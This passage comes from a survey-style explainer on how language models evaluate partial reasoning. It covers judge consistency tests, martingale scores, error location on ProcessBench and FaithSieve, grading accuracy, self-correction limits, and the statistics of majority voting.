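Researchers can test scores for promise against sampled completions, but these need an answer key and give only an estimate. In tasks with strict rules, a program can sometimes calculate whether success is still possible. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, did this for block stacking, sliding puzzles and eight other kinds of planning problem. A planner, a program that searches for the shortest sequence of moves, sorted nearly a million possible moves into five grades:

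| Move | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Is usable but not the best | 0.75 |
| Lies on a shortest route | 1 |

Pisano and Navigli made these labels mainly to train PRMs, but they kept some of the problems for testing, including one whole kind that was left out of training. The labels involve no human disagreement, but their numerical values are still a choice. If a program rejects illegal moves and lets the solver try again, an illegal move does little harm, while a legal move into a dead end makes the problem unsolvable. Yet the dead end has the higher score. The planner's labels also describe what a perfect solver could do, and a language model may fail from a position that a planner would solve.

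### Does a judge agree with itself?

Some tests need neither a planner nor an answer key. If a judge prefers solution A to solution B, it should still prefer A when B comes first in the prompt. If it also prefers B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these two requirements into measures.

The test used 650 questions with six answers each. Six answers form 15 pairs, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. Its verdict when answer i comes first is y<sub>ij</sub>, which is 1 if it prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. If the judge is consistent, y<sub>ij</sub> = −y<sub>ji</sub>. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of the 15 pairs that break this rule. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce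 a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

Feng and colleagues built an easy version of the test with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard version with six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard version is closer to a search, where an evaluator compares several continuations by the same solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7 percent of the easy pairs and 25 percent of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14 and 44 percent. Feng and colleagues summarize the hard result as nearly a quarter for both models, but that fits only Gemini. Having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced instability by 16 percent.

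The second measure seems to detect illogical ranking, but it mostly counts the same sensitivity to order again. Each pair on which the judge contradicts itself requires at least one change, so instability alone accounts for 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes that Gemini needed on an average hard question.

If the true preferences form a ranking, the number of changes is also a lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts. For example, when at least four verdicts must change to produce a ranking, at least four are wrong. More could be wrong, because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent if no two answers have the same length, and so is one that calls every pair a tie.

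Consistency and accuracy go together to some extent. Across 13 models, both measures had rank correlations of nearly 0.9 with error rates on RewardBench 2, a test with known preferences. But a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is little help in judging whether a particular consistent verdict is right. The main advantage of testing consistency is its low cost. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run costs less than $7, compared with about $82,000 for having people make the same comparisons.

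### Does a reasoner change its mind in predictable ways?

Another test that needs no labels is to check how confidence changes during reasoning. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance but expects to say 80 percent after more thought, the forecaster should already say 80 percent. New considerations may move a rational forecaster's estimate up or down, but the current estimate equals the average of the possible later ones. This is called the martingale property.

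He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far language models depart from it. They took the belief b<sub>prior</sub> at the start of a stretch of reasoning and the change Δb by its end, and fitted a straight line over many questions:

Δb = M × b<sub>prior</sub> + c + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance of b<sub>prior</sub> and Δb divided by the variance of b<sub>prior</sub>, and it should be about 0. If beliefs that start at 0.8 end at 0.84 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.2 end at 0.16, then M = 0.08 / 0.6 = 0.13. This positive slope means that the model tends to become surer of whatever it believed first, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

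They tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned the belief scores. With chain-of-thought reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from 0.

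The forecasting questions had known outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare M with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Combinations with M further from 0 tended to have higher, and therefore worse, Brier scores. They could not show the same link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

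A positive M shows that something is wrong, but the reasoning may not be at fault. Suppose a model starts at 60 percent on a group of questions where the answer is yes 80 percent of the time, and reaches 80 percent after reasoning. The change was predictable, but only because the first estimate was too close to 50 percent, and the final one is right. The measurement may also be at fault, since a text usually sounds more definite at the end than at the beginning, and GPT-4o could have scored the tone. Conversely, a model whose estimates never change has an M of exactly 0, however wrong those estimates are.

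The martingale property also applies to promise. If a solver has a 60 percent chance of success from a partial solution, its chances after the next step must average 60 percent over all the steps it might write. So if an evaluator's scores for promise tend to fall as the solver continues, and nobody has pruned any of the solutions, the scores cannot all be accurate. Researchers could detect this fall without knowing any of the answers, but they would miss an evaluator whose scores were too high by the same amount at every step.

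### What a small labeled sample adds

Even a few labels can reveal an evaluator's consistent mistakes if some of those labels go to cases where its confidence appears high. When training their own evaluator, Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and measured how often it gave its most common verdict. Experts then labeled the solutions with the least agreement, which were the most useful for training, and a small share of those with high agreement, to catch overconfidence.

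Suppose an evaluator gives stable verdicts on 900 of 1,000 solutions and unstable ones on the other 100. Experts label 50 randomly chosen solutions from each group and find 5 wrong verdicts in the stable group and 20 in the unstable group. This suggests about 90 errors among the 900 and 40 among the 100, so the evaluator is wrong about 13 percent of the time. If the experts had labeled only the unstable group, they would have estimated the error rate at 40 percent and missed the roughly 90 errors in the stable group.

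A sample like this gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen cases, its true accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. That is enough to reject an evaluator that is little better than guessing, but not to choose between two good ones. Labeling can also be slow. At the pace of the Hard2Verify experts, 100 solutions would take about 250 hours.

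## How well do language models judge unfinished reasoning?

The best language models of 2026 find most of the errors in a written solution when prompted to look for them, and they usually identify the step that contains the error. They are less reliable at deciding how much an error should count, and there is less evidence that they can judge their own work. Most tests use finished solutions, so the results may overstate how well models judge unfinished ones.

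### Ways to ask for a score

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judgment as

R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C)

where X is the text to evaluate, C is the rest of the prompt (instructions, criteria, perhaps some graded examples), and θ stands for the model's parameters. X can be one text, which gets a verdict of its own, or several, which the judge compares. For a single partial solution, the result R usually takes one of four forms.

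A language model can judge unfinished reasoning by giving it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. Scores are easy to average, but prompts rarely define what a 6 means. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate the coherence of short passages this way, five times each. The ratings of a passage typically differed by only about half a point, though they could all have been wrong.

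A judge can also choose a category, such as sure, maybe or impossible. Categories are easier to define, but a program has to convert them into numbers to rank partial solutions, and the ranking can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose three judgments of partial solution A are sure, impossible and impossible, while B gets three maybes. If sure counts as 2, maybe as 1 and impossible as 0, B wins by 3 to 2. If sure counts as 20 instead, A wins by 20 to 3.

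The third form uses the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next token. A program prompts the model to judge whether the latest step is correct, then reads the probability of the token "correct". If "correct" has a probability of 0.6 and "incorrect" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This produces a fine-grained score from a single token of output. But not every company gives access to these probabilities, and the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

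In the fourth form, the judge writes a critique and then a verdict. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires a detailed analysis followed by CORRECT or INCORRECT. In a stricter version, the model must act as a grader "who pretends not to know much math", quoting a few sentences at a time and checking each passage without filling in any gaps itself.

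Critiques take much more computation than the other forms. Suppose a problem takes 200 tokens and its solution has 20 steps of 100 tokens each. A judge that scores the solution after every step reads about 25,000 tokens because it rereads the earlier steps each time, though software can store and reuse some of that work. One-token verdicts add only 20 tokens of output, while 500-token critiques add 10,000, five times the length of the solution.

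The choice of model also affects cost and accuracy. *ProfBench* (2025) tests whether judges can tell if professional reports meet given criteria. GPT-4.1 read about 1,600 tokens per judgment, answered in one token and cost $11.31 for the run. An open 235-billion-parameter Qwen model cost $0.48 and scored slightly higher, 77.3 against 76.3. Savings seem harder to find when checking proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the strongest models judge proofs well but cost too much to use on a large collection, and that the cheaper judges it tried were inaccurate or biased.

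### The Game of 24 in 2023

Yao and colleagues used categories to search for solutions to the Game of 24. They tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted from easy to hard by how long people take to solve them.

At each step, GPT-4 proposed several possible equations. Using a second prompt, the value prompt, it then judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The value prompt included worked examples with a short lookahead. For 10 and 14, the example shows 10 + 14 = 24, followed by the verdict "sure".

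In an illustration from the paper, GPT-4 judges whether 10, 13 and 13, the dead end from the first section, can make 24. It tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, decides that the numbers are too big, and answers "impossible". The answer is correct, but the reasoning doesn't prove it. The numbers 12, 13 and 25 have a larger sum, yet 12 + 25 − 13 = 24.

GPT-4 judged each partial solution three times, and a beam search kept the best one or the best five at each level.

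| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9 |
| Search keeping 1 partial solution | 45 |
| Search keeping 5 partial solutions | 74 |
| Best of 100 chains, picked by an oracle | 49 |

The oracle in the last row counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains is right. About 60 percent of single chains had already failed after the first equation, which helps explain why choosing among partial solutions worked so much better than writing more chains.

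The search also changed how GPT-4 proposed steps, by giving it the remaining numbers and asking for several possible next equations at once. Yao and colleagues do not report the same search with random scores, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4 to 45 percent came from better judgment.

Looking ahead is also easier for a judge in this game than in most half-finished proofs, which are further from completion. After two equations, only two numbers remain, and the judge can tell whether a solution is still possible by checking six results.

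In a second task, small crosswords, GPT-4 judged whether each remaining clue could still be filled in. It sometimes rejected correct boards because it did not know a word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

OpenAI had not trained this GPT-4 to reason at length before answering, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### How often do judges find the wrong step?

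Prompted judges became much better at locating errors during 2024. Zhang and colleagues compared several on ProcessBench, where GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9 and o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had 87.9. The gap was 14 points on GSM8K and 29 on the harder Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45 percent of the errors and accepted 66 percent of the flawless solutions, while o1-mini located 75 percent of the errors and accepted 92 percent of the flawless solutions.

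Training a model to solve mathematics did not by itself make it a good judge. The specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5, while the general model of the same size scored 61.2. On Omni-MATH, the specialized model passed 96 percent of the flawless solutions but located only 19 percent of the errors.

Most results for 2026 models come from harder tests. *FaithSieve* used 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level proofs, all written by GPT-4o. Experts had marked the first wrong step in each flawed proof. Each judge read the problem and the whole proof once. The table gives the percentage of proofs for which each judge correctly said whether there was an error, and the percentage for which it also identified the first wrong step if there was one.

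| Judge | Olympiad: verdict right | Olympiad: step also right | University: verdict right | University: step also right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6 | 57.7 | 75.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0 | 53.7 | 76.5 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 |

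These are plain accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with ProcessBench F1 scores. Chance could explain the small differences among the top three on the olympiad proofs. It is less likely to explain why DeepSeek scored 24 points higher on university proofs than on olympiad ones. A judge's accuracy on one kind of mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

GPT-5.4 detected an error but identified the wrong step in 16 percent of the olympiad proofs. This matters mainly for a solver that resumes from the last correct step.

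The FaithSieve system, which breaks each proof step into small moves and has the model review them separately, helped the weaker judge more. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at naming the right step on the olympiad proofs rose from 53.7 to 71.1 percent, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 72.3 to 73.4 percent.

The full system also translated some of the moves into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.4 percent. Lean checks only the statement it receives, which may differ from the one intended in the proof. FaithSieve therefore scored how faithful each translation was before using the result. When the researchers relaxed the faithfulness requirement, accuracy fell to 70.9 percent, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 reading the proof on its own.

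Judges also locate errors less accurately as tasks get more complex. In *AgentProcessBench*, which covers agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 76.7 percent of steps correctly on a set of questions that need several facts and 73.8 percent on a harder set of assistant tasks. Its accuracy at finding the first error dropped much more, from 70.0 to 53.2 percent. A judge that misses the first error, or marks an earlier correct step as wrong, gets the location wrong even if it labels every other step correctly.

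In research mathematics, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that human experts confirmed 67 to 83 percent of the proofs a model had accepted. Even an accurate judge can have a rate this low when most of the proofs are wrong, and the models being tested proved only 7 to 12 percent of the lemmas. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proofs are right, and a judge accepts 90 of those and 27 of the 900 wrong ones, it has rejected 97 percent of the wrong proofs, but only 77 percent of the proofs it accepted are right. A search on a hard problem faces the same difficulty, because most of its partial solutions will fail.

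LemmaBench also tried having the judge check every step and accept a proof only if all of them passed. This judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a person would have ignored.

### An error may only show later

A judge that reads a solution from the beginning can reject a step that merely exposes an earlier mistake. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the original mistake from the step that exposes it, using two checks. The incoming check tests whether a step follows from the problem and earlier steps, and the outgoing check tests whether it is a sound basis for the next step. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, their system examines that part of the solution in more detail. It then lists possible sources of the error, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency disappears.

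This made little difference on short problems. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system and a method that only read forward each located 68.1 percent of the errors in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The system's advantage grew as the reasoning got longer. On an arithmetic task that involves adding up a triangle of numbers, Llama 3.3 scored 98.4 with the system and 99.4 with the forward method at the smallest size. At the largest size, it scored 56.5 with the system and 46.6 with the forward method.

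A search cannot run the outgoing check on its newest step, because that step has no next step yet. It could partly make up for this by rescoring earlier steps whenever it adds a new one, and by keeping a few alternatives for a step or two before pruning them.

### Finding an error and knowing what it costs

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model judges score mathematical work as experienced graders would. They collected handwritten answers from three high-school exams held in September and October 2025, covering topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. After converting the handwriting to text and removing unreadable answers, they chose 224 answers, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts scored every answer step by step.

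For comparison, Mao and colleagues had several small models write another 224 solutions to the same problems, imitating students. Experts graded these too, and the two sets had similar shares of weak, middling and strong solutions.

Four judges then received each problem with a reference solution, a scoring guide and the answer to be graded, and had to analyze the steps before giving a score. The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's) and the share of scores that were off by at least two points. In the paper's detailed examples, a problem is worth 14 points.

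| Judge | Students: squared error | Students: off by 2 or more (%) | Models: squared error | Models: off by 2 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 26.3 | 1.42 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 28.7 | 1.24 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 41.1 | 2.55 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 48.7 | 7.12 | 43.4 |

Human graders agreed with each other more closely than Gemini agreed with the expert. When a second person graded 50 of the student answers, the two human scores matched exactly for 82 percent of them and never differed by two points or more. Gemini matched the expert score for 38 percent of the student answers and 68 percent of the model-written ones.

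The judges often gave too many points even when they had found the mistake. In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini labelled this a major error but still gave credit for the later steps, which applied sensible methods to the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In another answer, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then summed a series incorrectly. Gemini noted both problems but awarded 10 points, while the expert awarded 5.

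Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. In 26, the main disagreement was over how heavily to penalize an error. In 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18 the problem was skipped steps or unusual presentation. One student wrote, without showing the algebra, that the law of cosines gave three equal sides. Gemini treated the algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9.

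This is partly a dispute about grading policy. Many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from a mistake, whereas the Hard2Verify test by Pandit and colleagues gives none. But Gemini's 11 points would be badly misleading in a search that needs a right answer, because the rest of the solution is about the wrong function. When a judge can identify the error but not how much it should count, it may be better to ask only for the first wrong step and let a program decide the consequences.

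Models can also be too strict. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. Their most common failure was to report an error in both. On one dataset, the models cited the sentence with the real error in an average of 70 percent of these pairs. A correction for leniency that worked on school mathematics would make these models worse at this task.

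Neither different prompts nor voting fixed the scoring errors in RealMath-Eval. Gemini's scores were off by at least two points on 28.7 percent of the student answers with the ordinary prompt, 34.8 percent when it had to verify the work first, and 31.2 percent when several copies voted. Even with two graded examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen stayed below 40 percent exact agreement.

Rewriting the student answers in a more standard style did little to make the judge more accurate. Of 72 answers it had scored inaccurately, 89 percent still received scores that were off by two points or more. The small improvement could be chance, because the sample contained only such answers, and some would get more accurate scores on a second attempt even without rewriting.

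Mao and colleagues suspect that students reason in ways that models predict poorly. They took the steps in which students and models had gone wrong and measured how well a separate model could predict the next step. The highest probability it gave any token in the actual next step averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since they compared only group averages and did not show that a judge scores a particular answer worse because it is hard to predict.

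Search methods usually evaluate model-written text, so the results for model-written work are more relevant here. These results may still be too favorable, because the judges had a reference solution and a scoring guide, which a solver of a new problem does not have.

### Can a model judge its own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own answers without outside help. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. Some earlier studies found improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

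Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph coloring and planning problems and reached a similar conclusion. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own solutions and much better when a reliable program checked them. Most of that benefit remained even when the program's only feedback was to try again.

People often expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one, and for many problems it is, when a suitable algorithm does the checking. Stechly and colleagues argue that checking need not be easier for a language model, which may answer both kinds of question by recalling similar text.

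The intuition that checking is easier than solving is even weaker for unfinished work. A finished expression is easy to check, but to be sure that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, a judge has to try the possible continuations, just as a solver would.

Although GPT-4 both proposed and judged the steps in Tree of Thoughts, the results contradict this pessimism less than they seem to, because a wrong judgment does less harm in a search than in revision. A search that keeps five partial solutions can misjudge some of them and still succeed, whereas a model that revises a right answer into a wrong one loses the right answer. In the same experiments, GPT-4 solved 27 percent of the games when it revised a direct answer up to ten times, compared with 7 percent without revision. But it was told whether each equation was correct, a kind of outside help that Huang and colleagues had excluded.

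*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique and a verdict after each of its own steps. The model was trained first on examples with critiques by GPT-5, and then by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers and for judging the final answer correctly.

| Training | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
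|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 98.8 | 88.6 |
| Plus reward for right answers | 95.7 | 78.8 |
| Plus reward for correct verdicts | 89.8 | 57.4 |

The fully trained model judged its own answers better than the version trained only on examples, but it still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. About half of its answers were right. At that rate, an answer it accepts has a 61 percent chance of being right, compared with 53 percent for the examples-only version.

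Writing critiques also did not improve the fully trained model's answers. It got 48.4 percent right with critiques and 48.5 percent without them. A critique helps only if it leads to a change, and this model had no search that could drop a step it had marked as wrong.

Much larger models may well do better. The gains from GPT-4o to the judges of 2026 are good evidence that language models can check at least some reasoning. But those tests mostly used solutions by other models, and a model that has misunderstood a theorem is likely to make the same mistake when it checks its own proof. Wang and colleagues, in their work on tracing errors, still describe self-correction as limited without strong outside feedback or an explicit check.

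For now, it seems safer to use a different model from the one that wrote the reasoning as the judge, or to have a program recompute whatever it can. Long reasoning alone doesn't make a model a reliable judge of its own work, since reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer when they review it.

### Order, length, fluency and familiar text

A judge's choice can depend on things other than the quality of the text. Al Masoud and colleagues mention position bias, in which the order of the candidates affects the result. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, judges contradicted themselves far more often when all the answers came from the same model, which suggests that position bias is a particular problem for a search. A solver can compare each pair in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie, but this doubles the number of comparisons and may produce many ties among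 similar continuations.

A judge may also score a longer partial solution higher because it looks closer to an answer, even though it has had more chances to go wrong. Studies of finished chatbot answers have found that some judges score longer ones higher even when the extra text adds nothing. It is less clear how strongly length affects judgments of reasoning steps. Comparing only partial solutions with the same number of steps removes part of the problem, though one solver's steps can be much wordier than another's.

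Fluent writing can hide an error, especially if the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gave a judge 21 difficult proofs, of which 10 were invalid. The judge caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed contained false mathematical claims that looked rigorous and concerned matters unfamiliar to the model. Ten invalid proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, but polished model-written text could easily cause the same kind of failure.

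Researchers often suspect that judges favor text like their own. The judges in RealMath-Eval were more accurate on model-written work, but that doesn't mean they scored it higher than it deserved. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, some smaller judges strongly favored proofs by certain models. The judges in *ProfBench* varied less. GPT-4.1's generosity toward reports by o3, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 differed by less than one point, although OpenAI makes both GPT-4.1 and o3.

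This favoritism matters most when a solver mixes work from several models. If one model wrote every candidate, a general preference for its style raises all the scores but leaves their order roughly unchanged. The higher scores can still let too many bad partial solutions pass if the program uses a fixed cutoff.

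## What can voting tell us about an unfinished solution?

A vote shows which answer or partial solution a language model picks most often. This is good evidence of correctness when the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample, and poor evidence when it often repeats the same mistake. Voting needs no answer key, but the best-known method counts final answers, which an unfinished solution doesn't have.

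### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes that method in three steps. First, a prompt with worked examples gets the model to write out its reasoning. Second, the model writes many solutions to the same problem (40 in the main tests), choosing tokens with some randomness so that the solutions differ. Third, a program extracts the final answer from each solution, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer.

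In one problem, the task is to find the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model always took the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Voting relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer by different routes, as these two did, while wrong solutions give different answers.

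Self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the size of that gain is mainly of historical interest. The gain depends on variety among the sampled solutions. An older model, LaMDA, improved from 17.1 to 27.7 percent when it reasoned in ordinary language, but only from 5.0 to 6.5 percent when it wrote bare equations, which allow less variety in the reasoning.

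To count votes, the program has to recognize when two answers are the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Comparing answers exactly works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two essays almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote.

Voting on answers also does not take into account how the model reached them. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, one sample correctly answered no but gave slightly wrong populations for the two cities. That sample counted as much in the vote as one with accurate figures.

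### Voting before there is an answer

Simply choosing the most common next step in unfinished work would often fail. With 4, 9, 10 and 13 in the Game of 24, the openings 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6 both lead to a solution, so they would split the vote. If a model tends to start with 4 + 9 = 13, that step could then win even though it can't lead to a solution. In ordinary prose, votes for the same step can also be split among dozens of wordings.

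Alternatively, a program can prompt the model to choose the most promising of several partial solutions, sample several replies and count the votes. Yao and colleagues compare this to self-consistency applied at each step, because it turns the choice of what to explore into a multiple-choice question. Different replies can vote for the same candidate even when the candidates are long pieces of prose.

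A vote only compares candidates on the same ballot. As Sharon points out, results from separate ballots therefore cannot rank partial solutions that come from different parents in the search tree. A continuation that wins four votes out of five against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins two out of five against strong ones. A search can put all the candidates on one ballot, but the judge then has much more to read.

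The other alternative is to finish each partial solution several times and see whether the endings agree. This resembles Monte Carlo estimation, except that nobody knows which endings are right. Take the earlier problem of two $40 shirts with 25 percent off and $5 shipping, which cost $65. One partial solution has correctly worked out a discount of $20, and another has wrongly put it at $25. Suppose a model completes each of them ten times:

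| Discount so far | Endings at $65 | Endings at $60 | Other endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| $25 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

If a partial solution's score is the share of its completions that agree with each other, the wrong partial solution scores higher, 80 percent to 70 percent, because most of its completions build on the mistake it already contains.

Pooling the endings works better here. The most common answer among all 20 is $65, with nine votes to eight for $60. It matches 70 percent of the endings from the right partial solution and 20 percent of those from the wrong one. But if the search had kept a third partial solution with the same mistake and the same endings, $60 would have won by 16 votes to 11, and both wrong partial solutions would have scored higher than the right one.

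Agreement also tends to rise as a solution gets longer, because there is less left to decide, so it is safer to compare partial solutions at a similar stage. Generating completions also takes a lot of computation. Ten completions for each of five candidates add up to 50 at every level of the search, whereas a vote on the candidates may need only five replies.

### Five plans, five votes

Yao and colleagues tried voting on a creative-writing task. GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. It wrote five short plans and voted five times on which was most promising. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted five times on those.

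They repeated this with 100 sets of sentences and had GPT-4 rate the coherence of the results from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Write the passage directly | 6.19 |
| Write one plan, then the passage (chain of thought) | 6.93 |
| Vote on plans, then on passages | 7.56 |
| Write directly, then revise up to five times | 7.67 |
| Vote on plans and passages, then revise | 7.91 |

Some of the researchers also compared voted passages with chain-of-thought passages, without knowing which was which. They preferred the voted passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similarly coherent. If they had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

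The whole procedure probably helped. The human comparison is the better evidence for this, because GPT-4 may have rated passages by the same criteria it used when voting. It is unclear, though, how much the votes on unfinished work contributed. Only the first vote was on plans, and the second was on finished passages. The procedure also produced five plans and five passages, while chain of thought produced one of each, and the experiment had no version that picked a plan at random. Revising a single passage did about as well without any votes.

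### How much can a vote help?

Suppose there are two options, and each of five independent votes is right with probability p. The majority is right if three, four or five votes are right:

P(majority right) = 10p<sup>3</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + 5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>5</sup>

When p is 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when p is 0.4. More votes widen the gap, and with 25 votes the figures are 85 and 15 percent.

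With more than two options, the right answer can win with much less than half the votes. If 30 percent of samples reach the right answer and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer will usually come first. But if 35 percent of samples share one wrong answer, that answer will usually win.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong result. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or the samples may happen to favor a different answer. For two options, they write the chance of a wrong majority as

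U = B + (1 − 2B)V

where B is 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. In the example with five votes, V is 0.32 in both cases. When p is 0.6, B is 0 and the majority is wrong 32 percent of the time. When p is 0.4, B is 1 and it is wrong 68 percent of the time. Extra samples shrink V but leave B unchanged, so when the most probable answer is wrong, they only make the wrong result more certain.

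### Votes that share a mistake

For a fixed problem and prompt, repeated samples from one model are independent in the narrow sense that one sample has no effect on the next. But they all have the same chance of being right, and this chance varies from problem to problem. A model that misreads a question once will probably misread it in most samples.

The table shows three models that are each right 60 percent of the time on average, on problems with two options.

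| Chance that one vote is right | One vote (%) | Five votes (%) | Very many votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every problem | 60 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.65 on half, 0.55 on half | 60 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 60 | 58 | 50 |

In the last row, five votes raise accuracy on the easy half from 90 to 99 percent and lower it on the hard half from 30 to 16 percent. The loss is larger than the gain, so voting makes this model slightly less accurate overall. The problems in the second row also differ in difficulty, but voting helps there because the model is right more than half the time on all of them. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that a majority still converges on the truth if shared causes never push the voters below even odds of being right.

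Researchers often summarize shared error as an effective number of votes:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two votes being right. When ρ is 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). *Odds Law* notes that when ρ is 0.1, even a thousand votes count as only about ten.

This number describes how steady the vote shares are, and steadier shares don't always make the vote more accurate. In the last row of the table, ρ is 0.375 and five votes count as two, yet they are less accurate than a single vote.

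*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case of correlated votes in language models that produce trading signals. Three repeated calls had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. A single call was right about 60 percent of the time and the majority of three was right 59.9 percent of the time, so the two extra calls did not improve accuracy. The majority of three independent calls would be expected to reach 64.9 percent.

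Position bias is one shared error that is easy to reduce. Shuffling the plans between votes changes which plan the bias favors, so much of it cancels out.

### Would different voters help?

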